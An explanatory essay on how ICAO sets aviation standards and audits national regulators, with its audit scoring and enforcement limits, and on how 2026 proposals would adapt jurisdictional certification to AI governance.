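# ICAO and the certification of national regulators as a model for AI oversight

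## What does it mean to certify a country's AI regulator?

Civil aviation has worldwide safety rules, but national governments license airlines, not a world authority. When a Kenyan airline flies passengers from Nairobi to New York, it does so with permission from Kenya's civil aviation authority, which examines its crews, training, maintenance and manuals before granting that permission and must keep inspecting it afterwards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits the Kenyan authority rather than the airline, to find out whether Kenya has the laws, inspectors and procedures to supervise an airline. The United States decides whether to admit the airline. American officials rely on Kenya's work rather than starting over if they trust the Kenyan authority, and they can keep the airline out if they don't.

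Some researchers want artificial intelligence to be overseen in the same way, under a system called jurisdictional certification. Each state would regulate its own AI companies, an international body would judge whether the state does so adequately, and other states would open or close their markets accordingly.

A few ordinary words have fairly exact meanings here. A *standard* is a written requirement that many states agree to apply, such as how a pilot must qualify or how an airline must keep its maintenance records. ICAO's standards and recommended practices fill 19 technical annexes, and national regulators implement and enforce them, according to an autumn 2026 essay in the newsletter Regroup Playbook. A *licence* is a regulator's permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. An *audit* is an outsider's check of somebody's practice against a standard. *Recognition* means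 that one state accepts another state's licence without repeating the checks behind it. *Market access* is permission to sell in a country or, for an airline, to fly there commercially.

Recognizing a foreign regulator is separate from granting market access. The delegates who met in Chicago in 1944 to write aviation's founding treaty agreed on technical matters such as weather reporting and pilot licensing, but they never really settled who could fly which routes. Governments have since traded landing rights in bilateral deals, so an airline with an excellent safety record may have no right to land in a given country. The more interesting case for AI is conditional market access, in which an airline has landing rights but cannot use them if the destination country distrusts its home regulator.

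### Products, firms and jurisdictions

People use "certify" for judgments about products, firms and whole jurisdictions, and all three can affect the same flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a product when it approves the design of a new airliner. The Kenyan authority certifies a firm when it finds an airline fit to carry passengers. The FAA also certifies a jurisdiction, or comes very close to doing so, when it decides in a separate programme whether Kenya's authority meets ICAO's standards. That decision is about Kenya's supervision, and it affects every Kenyan airline that wants to fly to the United States. ICAO also audits states, but it publishes findings about them and does not issue certificates.

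Certifying a country's AI regulator, or jurisdictional certification, means examining whether the public authority or authorities that oversee AI companies in that country meet international standards. The regulator would still be responsible for product certification, which means testing a particular model before its developer releases it, and firm certification, which means examining the developer's security, internal controls and way of deciding what is safe to release. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, describes an international body that "certifies that the regulatory regimes adopted within individual jurisdictions meet international standards". The paper takes ICAO as one model, alongside the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering.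 A country could fail certification because its rules are too lax or because it doesn't enforce them, and it would then lose valuable trade. The proposal excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes.

Certifying a country's AI regulator provides less information about any one system than testing that system does, because a competent regulator can pass a dangerous model by mistake and a country with no regulator may produce a harmless one. The certificate gives other states a reason to expect that somebody with the power to stop a bad release is paying attention. Its value depends on how closely good supervision is linked to safe products. Researchers can look for that link in aviation accident statistics, but for AI it is still largely conjecture.

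What to certify is also less obvious in AI than in aviation. Aviation authorities are recognisable institutions that do much the same work everywhere. American oversight of the most capable AI models in the summer of 2026 was partly improvised. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) counted two interventions within weeks, one over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and one over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In Anthropic's case, the Commerce Department issued an order restricting foreign access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). An auditor judging "the American AI regulator" from those episodes would first have to work out which agency to assess.

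### Why the idea appeals for AI

States would keep control of licensing. The international body could declare that a regulator falls short, but it could not approve a model that the state had refused or withdraw an approval that the state had given. This matters greatly to governments that see AI as a source of military and economic power. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a coalition of democracies with common AI policies and shared supplies of chips. He supports strong regulation, yet he specifies a coalition "with each nation retaining full authority over its own affairs".

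The second attraction is that no international inspector would need to enter a laboratory. Inspectors can physically examine aircraft and uranium enrichment plants, but developers train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, inside data centres with little outside visibility. SiliconANGLE gives this as the reason enforcement is the open question for any international AI body. Regroup Playbook goes further, calling nuclear-style verification nearly impossible for software that people can copy, modify and share across borders. An inspectorate with a right of entry would also require companies to show trade secrets to foreigners. An auditor of regulators could instead work mostly from a country's statutes, staffing, test records and enforcement decisions.

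Certifying a national regulator only shifts the problem of visibility. National officials, or testers they trust, still have to get inside the laboratory, and the international auditor then has to determine whether the regulator really examined a model or just signed and filed the developer's own report. The advantage is that the inspector is a domestic official with domestic legal powers, whom a company can't easily turn away as a foreigner.

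### Who invoked aviation in 2026, and for what

Aviation became a common comparison in AI politics during 2026, but most of the people who used it were asking for something other than an AI equivalent of ICAO.

Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, wrote on LinkedIn on 17 September that "in time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI". According to the Straits Times article *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, she meant set-ups like the thousands of standards and regulations that cover the manufacture and servicing of aircraft and the management of airspace and airports. She argued that without such assurances, passengers and crew would not trust aircraft enough to board, and civil aviation would never have grown. She concluded that Singapore should develop ways to test AI systems, improve its ability to evaluate advanced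 models, and give organisations practical guidance. She also wanted international collaboration, and pointed to a scientific forum that Singapore hosts. These measures are national safeguards and an exchange of research, which fall well short of a body that assesses regulators.

One reader replied to her post that "AI Is Not an Airplane", The Independent Singapore reported in *Amid global calls for AI slowdown, Minister Josephine Teo shares her take*. The commenter argued that aviation has a fairly controlled physical environment and clear engineering parameters, whereas an AI system's behaviour can change with training, interaction and the setting in which people use it. This is most directly an argument against copying aviation's product tests. It also applies indirectly to jurisdictional certification, because nobody can judge a regulator's testing without some agreement on what a good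 test is.

At a virtual meeting of leaders hosted by Norway and Finland on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he wanted AI to copy a different part of aviation, the practice of studying incidents and near misses. He proposed starting with a pilot in which interested countries agree on common categories of incident and exchange the information securely "before considering a wider framework" (quoted in AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). He observed that the world learns about the safety of frontier models from their developers, though governments and businesses also encounter failures. A reporting scheme would not rate regulators, but it would give a future auditor of regulators information to use.

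Amodei's aviation model is the FAA, specifically its certification of products. In his June essay he proposes that a qualified third party test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a model's release. This all happens within one country. Regroup Playbook also credits him with backing a "global standards body" that summer, but the essay does not use that phrase or mention ICAO. It does propose an international scheme somewhat like jurisdictional certification, in which a coalition would progressively admit countries "prepared to meet the coalition's standards" and its members would deny advanced chips to adversaries. Amodei does not say who would decide whether a country meets those standards.

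Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, published his own plan in July. Axios describes it as a FINRA for AI, after the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American securities brokers regulate themselves under federal supervision. AI companies would pay for a standards body, and the federal government would oversee it. Developers would at first submit their models for review voluntarily, but the reviews could later become a condition of entering the market. Hassabis did not base the plan on aviation, and market access would depend on a model's review rather than on the quality of a foreign regulator. He did, however, also urge Washington to lead on shared international standards.

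Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest of the three to proposing that states be certified. At the AI Impact Summit in India, he said that the world may need "something like an IAEA" (the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear facilities), as Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported. In June he floated an international forum on AI standards when technology executives met the leaders of the G7. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) quotes an OpenAI official calling it a space for "the different democratic countries". On 1 July he set out the idea in the *Financial Times*, listing global aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA among its models. Axios summarises his forum as one that "certifies countries, companies and safety standards" and uses access to frontier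 models and markets as leverage. SiliconANGLE quotes a looser passage from the article, in which the forum would make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". Testing whether a nation follows the rules might mean auditing its regulator, but it might equally mean checking how its government uses AI or whether it has signed up at all.

Less prominent people explicitly called for an ICAO-like body. Alan Tan, a professor of aviation law at the National University of Singapore, suggested that in time states could create a UN-sponsored treaty and agency "akin to ICAO in aviation". But he cautioned in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* that although nobody disputes the need for rigorous aircraft safety, there is little agreement on how far AI developers should put safety first. He expected any such effort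 to fail without the United States and China.

Regroup Playbook argues for an "ICAO for AI" at more length, but disagrees with Trager and colleagues about linking safety rules to trade. The newsletter attributes the success of the 1944 negotiations to keeping safety rules apart from commercial competition. It would therefore have all states work together on making their rules compatible, and leave export controls and access to computing power to bilateral deals and smaller coalitions. Trager and colleagues deliberately link safety rules to trade, because the threat of losing trade would bring reluctant states in. Both can fairly cite aviation, where the standards are multilateral and each state polices its own border. But an "ICAO for AI" that only wrote standards and collected incident reports would not certify any regulators, so readers have to check whether someone using the phrase wants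 the shared standards or the border enforcement.

Governments, meanwhile, were asking for an international institution, but not specifically one like ICAO. On 21 September Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a two-page statement signed by 22 leaders, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification", and convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability. The statement does not mention aviation. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to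 Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That model is substantially different, because IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites themselves, while jurisdictional certification is meant to make direct international inspection unnecessary. "Verification" in the statement could cover either method.

The statement is not binding and creates no agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, and neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories. Nine more countries joined soon afterwards, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, endorsed exploring an institution in almost the same words, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier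 AI models* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, separately proposed a global body for "technological stability" that would help to set rules and limits, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*.

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron gathered about fifty participants in Paris, including several heads of government, the US Treasury secretary and executives of seven AI companies. The meeting ended with a "Paris Call" on AI safety. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists the commitments: a common framework for evaluating models, a public repository for the results that are not sensitive, stronger early warning of serious incidents, and a study of whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Developers also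 promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems, and governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. The article reports no commitment to let outsiders audit national regulators.

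## How does ICAO set rules that states follow?

The governments that met in Chicago in 1944 gave ICAO very little power over themselves. Article 1 of the treaty they drew up, the Chicago Convention, recognizes that every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory". Under Article 6, an airline needs a state's permission to run a scheduled international service over or into its territory, and the state can attach conditions. The UK Foreign Office's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1953) prints the original wording. States have since amended the treaty, but among the articles discussed here, the 2006 edition of ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* lists changes only to the two that set the size of ICAO's Council and of its technical commission.

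Each state kept the right to refuse foreign airlines and took on some duties in return. It must work with the others towards uniform technical rules (Article 37), apply its air regulations to foreign and domestic aircraft alike (Article 11), and accept foreign certificates that meet a common minimum (Article 33). The Convention covers only civil aircraft, not military, customs or police aircraft. It now has 193 member states.

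### Routes and bilateral agreements

The Chicago delegates left routes to bilateral deals because the Americans wanted airlines to compete for them more or less freely, while the British wanted an international authority to allocate them. Article 6 let every government bargain with access to its airspace. Britain and the United States signed an early deal, Bermuda I, in 1946, and many other countries copied it. More than 4,000 bilateral air services agreements now exist, and every attempt to replace them with a worldwide agreement has failed.

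On safety, Bermuda I did little more than repeat Article 33. The agreement that replaced it in 1977 added a procedure that nearly all later safety clauses follow. A government that doubts its partner's oversight first asks for consultations. If it finds the partner below ICAO's minimum standards, it notifies the partner of the failings and the corrections it expects. If the partner doesn't act within a reasonable time, the first government can withhold, revoke or restrict permission for the partner's airlines to fly. This makes ICAO standards part of a contract between two states, and a state that fails to meet them can lose routes.

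A safety clause appears in 58 per cent of 620 published agreements dating from 1946 to 2022. Of the 263 agreements without one, 237 date from the twentieth century. About seven in ten of the safety clauses also let a government suspend an airline's permission immediately if necessary for safety, and just over half provide for ground inspections of the other side's aircraft. These figures may understate how common safety terms are, because most agreements are unpublished and governments can put such terms in confidential side documents.

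A state can also suspend a bilateral agreement over a breach more easily than it can suspend the Convention. In general treaty law, a state injured by a serious breach can suspend a treaty with one partner, but it can't suspend a treaty among many states on its own. Aquilina (2024), in *Enhancing the Enforcement Powers of ICAO in Aviation Safety and Security*, reads a 1972 judgment of the International Court of Justice to mean that India had no right to suspend the Chicago Convention towards Pakistan on its own. A government that distrusts a foreign regulator therefore has a stronger legal basis if it acts under the air services agreement between the two states.

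This complicates Regroup Playbook's argument that aviation succeeded because its founders kept safety apart from commerce. The founders did separate the two in the multilateral treaty, but from the 1970s governments linked them again in bilateral agreements, and much of the pressure to meet ICAO's standards now comes from those agreements.

### From proposal to national law

ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices (SARPs). A new one usually starts when ICAO, a state or an international organization notices a problem, according to *Making SARPs*, a guide by the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA). A panel or working group then drafts a text. Its members are mostly specialists from governments and industry, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

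The panel's draft goes next to the Air Navigation Commission, which handles 17 of the 19 annexes. States nominate its members and the Council appoints them, but they don't represent their governments. ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission* says they "act independently" and use their expertise on behalf of civil aviation as a whole. The Commission reviews the draft, sends it to states and industry for comment, revises it, and makes a final recommendation to the Council. The recommendation comes with an impact assessment and an implementation plan, according to Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard*.

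The Council is a permanent body of states that the full membership elects every three years. Under Article 54(l), it adopts standards and, "for convenience", designates them as annexes to the Convention. Most Council decisions need a simple majority, but Article 90 requires two-thirds of the Council to adopt an annex, and ICAO applies the same threshold to amendments. That threshold was 24 votes in a Council of 36 and is 27 in a Council of 40, the size that states approved in June 2026, according to CAPA's *ICAO Council to expand from 36 to 40 member states* (2026). However, Shepardson and Lampert (2024) report for Reuters that ICAO sets its standards by consensus.

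After the vote, the Council sends the text to every member state. According to ICAO's chart of the process, states have three months to object, and those that don't respond are counted as accepting. The text takes effect unless a majority register disapproval, which would now take 97 of the 193 states. It becomes effective about four months after adoption and applicable, meaning that states should apply it, about four months after that. ICAO puts the time from first proposal to adoption at roughly two years, so a typical standard becomes applicable a little under three years after it is first proposed.

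New limits on aircraft carbon emissions have a somewhat longer timetable, which gives manufacturers years of notice. ICAO's environmental committee recommended tighter limits in February 2025, and the Council adopted them on 27 March 2026, applicable from 1 January 2027. But CAPA's *ICAO adopts 'much more demanding environmental rules' for new aircraft* (2026) reports that the limit for new designs, 10 per cent stricter than before, starts only in 2031, and that aircraft types already in production have until 2035.

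This process is slow, but it's much quicker than changing the treaty. An amendment to the Convention needs a two-thirds vote of the Assembly, in which every member has a vote, and then ratification by at least two-thirds of the members. It binds only the states that have ratified it. ICAO needed 128 ratifications to add four seats to the Council. The founders kept technical detail in the annexes, which lets the Council revise it repeatedly. A paper from the Council of the European Union (2026) lists the ninety-fifth amendment to parts of the telecommunications annex among the items for ICAO's session early that year.

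This flexibility comes with weaker legal force. The Convention's drafters said that they gave the annexes "no compulsory force", and Panama's delegation recorded its view in 1944 that they were recommendations only. A pilot or airline must obey a standard once a national authority has written it into national rules. In *ICAO*, a profile on the recruitment site Impactpool, ICAO likewise says that its standards never override national requirements and that states enforce only their own regulations. The exception is the high seas, where no state is sovereign and the rules made under the Convention apply directly under Article 12.

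### Standards, recommended practices and differences

The ICAO Assembly defined "standards" and "recommended practices" in 1947, giving states a different duty under each. A standard is a specification that is "necessary" for the safety or regularity of international flight, and states "shall conform" to it. A recommended practice is "desirable", and states "shall endeavour to conform" to it.

Yet a state can decline to follow even a standard. Under Article 38, a state that finds it impracticable to comply, or thinks it needs a different rule, must immediately notify ICAO of the difference between its practice and the standard. When the Council amends a standard, the state has 60 days from adoption to give notice or say what it intends to do. ICAO's chart sets a later working deadline, one month before the amendment applies. The Council must then tell all other states about the difference.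 The Convention imposes no such duty for recommended practices, and Aquilina infers that states need not report departures from them.

A notified difference isn't necessarily a safety problem, since a state may have chosen a stricter rule. Where the rule is weaker, an airline planning a route can learn from the notice that an airport or air traffic service works differently from the ICAO norm, and a foreign regulator can decide whether the gap matters.

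The system works only if states give notice of their differences, and many that are short of money and technical staff don't. The Convention has no effective penalty for this. A state that files nothing has legally accepted the standard, but it may comply, may not have checked, or may know that it falls short and prefer not to say. Other governments can't tell which from the register. This is one reason ICAO now audits states rather than relying on their own declarations.

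### Recognition under Article 33

Article 33 gives states their strongest reason in the Convention to meet the standards. If Kenya registers an airliner, for example, it must issue or validate the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness and the crew's licences. Every other member state must recognize those documents if Kenya's requirements for them were "equal to or above the minimum standards" set under the Convention.

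Without this duty, an airline serving thirty countries might have to put each pilot through thirty licensing systems. The condition attached to the duty acts as a penalty. If Kenya's requirements fall below the minimum, other states no longer have to recognize its certificates. They can refuse without first winning a vote at ICAO or proving a case in court, and refusal by a single country with an important airport can seriously harm the airlines of the state that fell short. This gives those airlines a motive to press their government for better regulation. ICAO has to write the minimum, but it doesn't have to punish states that miss it.

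Articles 39 and 40 apply the same logic to individual certificates and licences. An aircraft that fails to meet an international airworthiness standard must have all its shortcomings listed on its certificate, and a pilot who doesn't fully meet the standard for a licence must have theirs listed on the licence. Neither may then fly internationally without permission from each state they enter. So a government can lawfully depart from a standard under Article 38, but its aircraft and crews may lose their automatic acceptance abroad.

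Article 33 has some large gaps, however. It refers to the *requirements* under which a state issued a certificate, so a government could copy ICAO's annexes into its law, employ hardly any inspectors, and still argue that its requirements are as strict as anybody's. The bilateral safety clauses are better drafted because they typically cover whether the other government administers the standards effectively, as well as whether it maintains them. Article 33 also doesn't specify who decides whether a country's requirements are good enough. The receiving state makes the first judgment itself, and may do so unfairly or on thin evidence. Finally, the article covers aircraft and crew but not an airline's operating licence or its right to fly a route, which is why the bilateral agreements matter so much.

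An AI version would need an equivalent of both parts of Article 33. Regulators would need a written minimum standard to meet, and developers would need to benefit enough from foreign recognition that losing it would matter to them.

### What ICAO cannot do

ICAO doesn't license airlines, and the Convention gives it no power to fine a state. Global Issues' *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* (2021) explains that ICAO also can't close a country's airspace, shut down a route, or condemn an airline for poor safety. When fighting breaks out beneath a flight path, the states concerned, not ICAO, are responsible for warning airlines and restricting flights.

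The Convention does provide for penalties, but only after a long legal process. Under Article 84, if states disagree about the meaning or application of the Convention or its annexes and can't settle the dispute by negotiation, any state concerned can ask the Council to decide. A party can appeal to an arbitral tribunal or the international court. An appeal normally suspends the Council's decision until the case is over, but a ruling on whether an airline is complying stays in force during the appeal unless the Council says otherwise. Under Article 87, if the Council finds that an airline is defying a final decision, every member state must keep that airline out of its airspace. Under Article 88, the Assembly must suspend the voting power of a state in default.

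On paper, Article 87 amounts to a worldwide ban, which is harsher than anything a single country could impose. But a state has to bring a case first, and governments have shown no wish to do so over poor safety oversight. Aquilina, citing a 2008 doctoral thesis by Jiefang Huang, reports that no state had ever filed an Article 84 case over failure to meet the standards. Neither sanction can therefore have been used through this procedure to punish a state for that failure.

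The cases that do reach the Council tend to be about conflicts between governments. On 12 May 2025 it voted that Russia had failed to uphold its obligations in the 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17. Truxal (2025) notes in *The Chicago system* that the vote was the first of its kind in ICAO's history. The case concerned the destruction of an airliner rather than a weakness in routine oversight, such as a regulator having too few inspectors.

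Article 54(j) gives the Council a gentler power to report a state's infractions to the other members. ICAO adopted a procedure for using it in 2005. The Secretary General first works with a state that has serious shortcomings and may offer technical help. If that fails, the case goes to the Council, which hears the state and can recommend a remedy with a deadline. If the state ignores the recommendation, the Secretary General informs every other member. Huang found that the Council had never formally used this power, although it had occasionally declared infractions, such as after the Soviet Union shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007.

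Aquilina wants to make the penalties usable by letting the Secretary General bring a case against a state before the Council when audits reveal failures that the state won't correct, so that no government would have to accuse another. This would require amending the Convention, which takes 128 ratifications, and the states most likely to face a case could decline to ratify. A further weakness, which Aquilina acknowledges, is that the Council is a political body with a history of giving no reasons for its decisions. In 2020 the international court advised it to start giving them. Such disputes also take up time that the Council needs for making rules. ICAO's legal director, Michael Gill, said in September 2026 that geopolitical quarrels were increasingly a "distraction" from work on standards, according to CAPA's *ICAO director of legal affairs* (2026). More prosecutions might well add to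 these quarrels.

States also enforce the rules unevenly against individual pilots and operators. Article 12 requires each state to ensure that aircraft over its territory, and its own aircraft anywhere, obey the local rules of flight, and that violators are prosecuted. A foreign crew may have flown home before anyone acts, so two authorities often have to cooperate. CAPA's *ICAO proposes solutions to improve enforcement of the 'Rules of the Air'* (2026) reports that in October 2026 ICAO called enforcement "inconsistent" and said that coordination was often lacking. ICAO's Legal Committee proposed the first guidance on carrying out Article 12, and a platform for states to notify each other of suspected violations and find the responsible official. The committee also wanted states to be free to use administrative penalties, civil actions or education as well as criminal prosecution. The proposals,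 which would all leave enforcement to the states, went to the Council for review.

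## How does ICAO audit a national regulator?

Until the 1990s ICAO had no routine way to check whether its members supervised their airlines. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* says that accidents became more frequent in the late 1980s and the 1990s, and that growing traffic threatened to make the trend worse. The background article *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)* describes concern at the 1992 Assembly about the "apparent inability" of some states to carry out their oversight duties. In 1995 some governments objected that ICAO had no mechanism to ensure every state met its obligations. ICAO responded with a programme of voluntary assessments, according to *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits*.

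In 1998 the Assembly called for "regular, mandatory, systematic and harmonized" audits of every member, so a state with a poor regulator could no longer stay out, as it could under the voluntary programme. ICAO attributes the decision to that programme's early success. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick wrote at the time that the audits gave ICAO its first "enforcement" powers. He was right to put the word in inverted commas, because ICAO could now examine any state's regulator but still couldn't penalise it.

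ICAO launched the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) in January 1999. The first audits covered only three annexes, on personnel licensing, aircraft operation and airworthiness, so a state could do well while neglecting its airports, air traffic control or accident investigations. In 2005 ICAO extended the audits to all the safety-related annexes, and it carried out about 40 a year until the end of 2010, visiting each state at least once. States found the repeated audits burdensome, and the fixed cycle sent auditors to strong and weak regulators alike. Since January 2013 ICAO has instead used "continuous monitoring", in which it collects information from states all the time and sends auditors where the risks seem greatest.

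The audit results also became more open. The 1998 resolution encouraged wider access to them, and in 2010 the Assembly said that information on states' safety performance should reach other governments and the travelling public. Anyone can now compare countries' scores on ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* page, and every member state can read the detailed findings on a restricted website.

### The eight critical elements

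ICAO divides a state's oversight system into eight critical elements. The averages in this table cover the 159 states that ICAO had examined under continuous monitoring by the end of 2024.

| Critical element | What the state must have or do | Average score, 2014 | Average score, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | An aviation law that gives inspectors access to aircraft, premises, staff and records | 73.9% | 78.3% |
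| 2. Regulations | Detailed national rules that carry out ICAO's standards | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| 3. Organization | Authorities with defined functions, enough staff and enough money | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| 4. Qualified staff | Minimum qualifications and regular training for technical personnel | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| 5. Technical guidance | Manuals, procedures, equipment and transport for inspectors, and guidance for industry | 63.8% | 71.7% |
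| 6. Licensing | Checks that people and companies meet the rules before they start work | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| 7. Surveillance | Planned, continuing inspection of those who hold licences and certificates | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | A way to get problems fixed on time, with penalties where necessary | 55.1% | 57.1% |

The elements depend on each other. An inspector who suspects that an airline is skipping maintenance checks needs a law that lets her into the hangar, a rule that requires the checks, and enough training to recognise the problem. The regulator also needs a procedure for making the airline fix the problem, or her inspection will achieve very little.

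ICAO calls the first five elements "establishment" because they cover what a state sets up, and the last three "implementation" because they cover how the state puts it into practice. Between 2014 and 2024, establishment scores rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points and implementation scores by only 3.7. States have evidently found it easier to write laws and manuals than to inspect airlines and make them fix faults.

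Auditors apply the elements across eight areas: legislation, the civil aviation organization, personnel licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation services, and aerodromes. Airworthiness had the highest average score in 2024, at 82.5 per cent, and accident investigation the lowest, at 56.1 per cent. Only 44 per cent of states have set up an independent authority to investigate accidents. The three areas ICAO added in 2005 still have the lowest scores, and ICAO suggests their later addition may be part of the reason.

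### From questionnaire to validation

The audit is based on a list of "protocol questions", each of which belongs to one area and one critical element. The edition that ICAO used from 2022 to 2024 had 790 questions. ICAO chooses which states to visit according to their earlier results, the amount of aviation they oversee, and their progress in correcting known problems.

Before a visit, the state answers the questions itself on ICAO's website. It marks each one satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable, explains the answer and attaches evidence, according to ICAO's *USOAP CMA Workshop* (2024). It also describes its aviation industry in a separate questionnaire. ICAO uses this material to plan the audit but doesn't accept the answers as results.

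A team then visits the authority, usually for about two weeks, as in the 2024 audits of the United States and China. ICAO doesn't have enough staff for this work, so it also uses experts lent by governments and regional bodies. Its roster had 114 auditors at the end of 2024.

The state has to prove that it complies. If auditors can't obtain enough evidence, they issue a finding and mark the question "not satisfactory". To show that it inspects its airlines, for example, an authority might produce its inspection plan, the inspectors' reports, and letters from airlines explaining how they corrected each fault. A manual describing how inspections should happen would be enough for a question about guidance, but not for one about surveillance.

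The state answers the findings with a corrective action plan. ICAO closes a finding only after verifying that the state has resolved every deficiency in it. ICAO can check a new law or procedure from its headquarters in Montreal. To check changes in practice, it generally sends a team back on a "coordinated validation mission". Corrections are slow. In 2025 ICAO recorded 2,862 new findings and closed 985, according to its audit newsletter, *USOAP Insight* (2026).

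Between visits, ICAO can send the state a mandatory information request. The state's memorandum with ICAO requires it to reply, and a late or incomplete reply can itself lead to a finding.

### How two states can both score 70 per cent

ICAO calls its main score "effective implementation". It covers all eight elements, not only the three that ICAO groups under "implementation". The formula is:

$$\text{Effective implementation} = \frac{\text{satisfactory questions}}{\text{applicable questions}} \times 100$$

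ICAO leaves out of the calculation any questions that don't apply to a state, so a country with no aircraft manufacturers doesn't lose marks for having nobody to supervise them. If 500 questions apply and the state satisfies 350, its score is 350 ÷ 500, or 70 per cent.

Every question counts equally, so the same score can describe very different regulators. Suppose that two states each face 300 questions about what they have set up and 200 about what they do in practice:

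| | Satisfactory on set-up (of 300) | Satisfactory on practice (of 200) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 170 (57%) | 180 (90%) | 70% |
| State B | 280 (93%) | 70 (35%) | 70% |

State A has outdated regulations and incomplete manuals, but its inspectors visit airlines regularly and make sure they fix faults. State B has excellent laws but seldom enforces them. Most passengers would prefer to fly with State A's airlines, although the state's inspectors may struggle if an airline challenges their powers in court.

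ICAO recognises the problem and calculates two narrower scores. One covers only licensing, surveillance and the resolution of safety issues. State A would score 90 per cent on it and State B 35 per cent. The other covers "priority" questions, which matter most to operational safety. Both scores appear on the restricted website. The public page charts states' scores by technical area, which may not show the difference between A and B.

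State B is the more realistic of the two. The world average for effective implementation rose from 62.5 per cent in 2014 to 68.7 per cent in 2024, and ICAO put it at 69 per cent for 2025. The 2024 regional averages for three of the elements show how far practice lags behind the law:

| ICAO region | Legislation | Surveillance | Resolution of safety issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and North Atlantic | 85% | 77% | 70% |
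| Middle East | 84% | 68% | 61% |
| Western and Central Africa | 83% | 48% | 36% |
| South America | 78% | 62% | 64% |
| North America, Central America and Caribbean | 75% | 58% | 57% |
| Eastern and Southern Africa | 74% | 46% | 38% |
| Asia and Pacific | 69% | 63% | 57% |

Western and Central Africa scores nearly as high as Europe on legislation but about half as high on resolving safety problems. An audit of legislation alone would miss almost all of the difference between the two regions.

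Staff shortages explain much of the lag, and ICAO calls them the main obstacle to effective oversight. It found that 45 per cent of states didn't ensure that their aviation or accident investigation authorities could recruit and keep enough qualified technical staff, partly because industry pays better. ICAO can recommend better pay for inspectors, but a finance ministry has to provide it. ICAO also found that about 40 per cent of states had no working procedure for stepping up penalties, from fines to suspension, against an airline that fails to correct faults in time.

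### Significant safety concerns

A low score is a general warning, but ICAO can also make a formal finding called a "significant safety concern". This means that a state lets the holder of a licence, certificate or approval use it without meeting the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. ICAO can raise a concern during an audit or a validation mission, or after an information request. It sends the technical details to the state's aviation authority, which must report regularly on its progress. It also sends them to all other member states, which can take whatever action they think necessary. ICAO closes the concern only after verifying that the state has corrected the problem.

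ICAO cautions that a concern doesn't necessarily mean that a particular airline is unsafe, because ICAO audits the authority and not the companies. This is somewhat at odds with the words "immediate safety risk" in its own definition of a concern. ICAO has established that nobody is adequately checking the airline, which may still be flying safely.

In its 2016 audit of the Kyrgyz Republic in Central Asia, ICAO raised two concerns, about how the state certified airlines and how it supervised them afterwards. Ahead of another audit in 2017, The Times of Central Asia reported that ICAO had made 128 comments for the country to address. A new Air Code, meant to bring the law closer to ICAO's standards, had already come into force. Changing practice was harder, and the country had substantial international help with it through ICAO's No Country Left Behind assistance programme. The state eventually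 resolved both concerns, according to ICAO's *NoCountryLeftBehind success*.

Kyrgyzstan's score was 81.43 per cent in 2017, according to Central Asian Light's *Kyrgyzstan receives high rating in ICAO audit*. ICAO audited the country again in September 2023, and the government later cited a score of 85.76 per cent from inspections in 2023 and 2024, as Interfax (2026) reported. Preliminary results of an audit showed no significant safety concerns, according to Central Asian Light's *Kyrgyzstan passed ICAO audit and claims to remove aviation from EU list*. But the European Union, which had banned all Kyrgyz airlines in 2006, didn't agree to lift the ban until May 2026, according to The Caspian Post's *Kyrgyzstan Removed from EU Air Safety Blacklist*. For about nine years the country had a score well above the world average while its airlines couldn't fly to the EU, so other governments evidently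 don't treat a high ICAO score as enough to admit a country's airlines.

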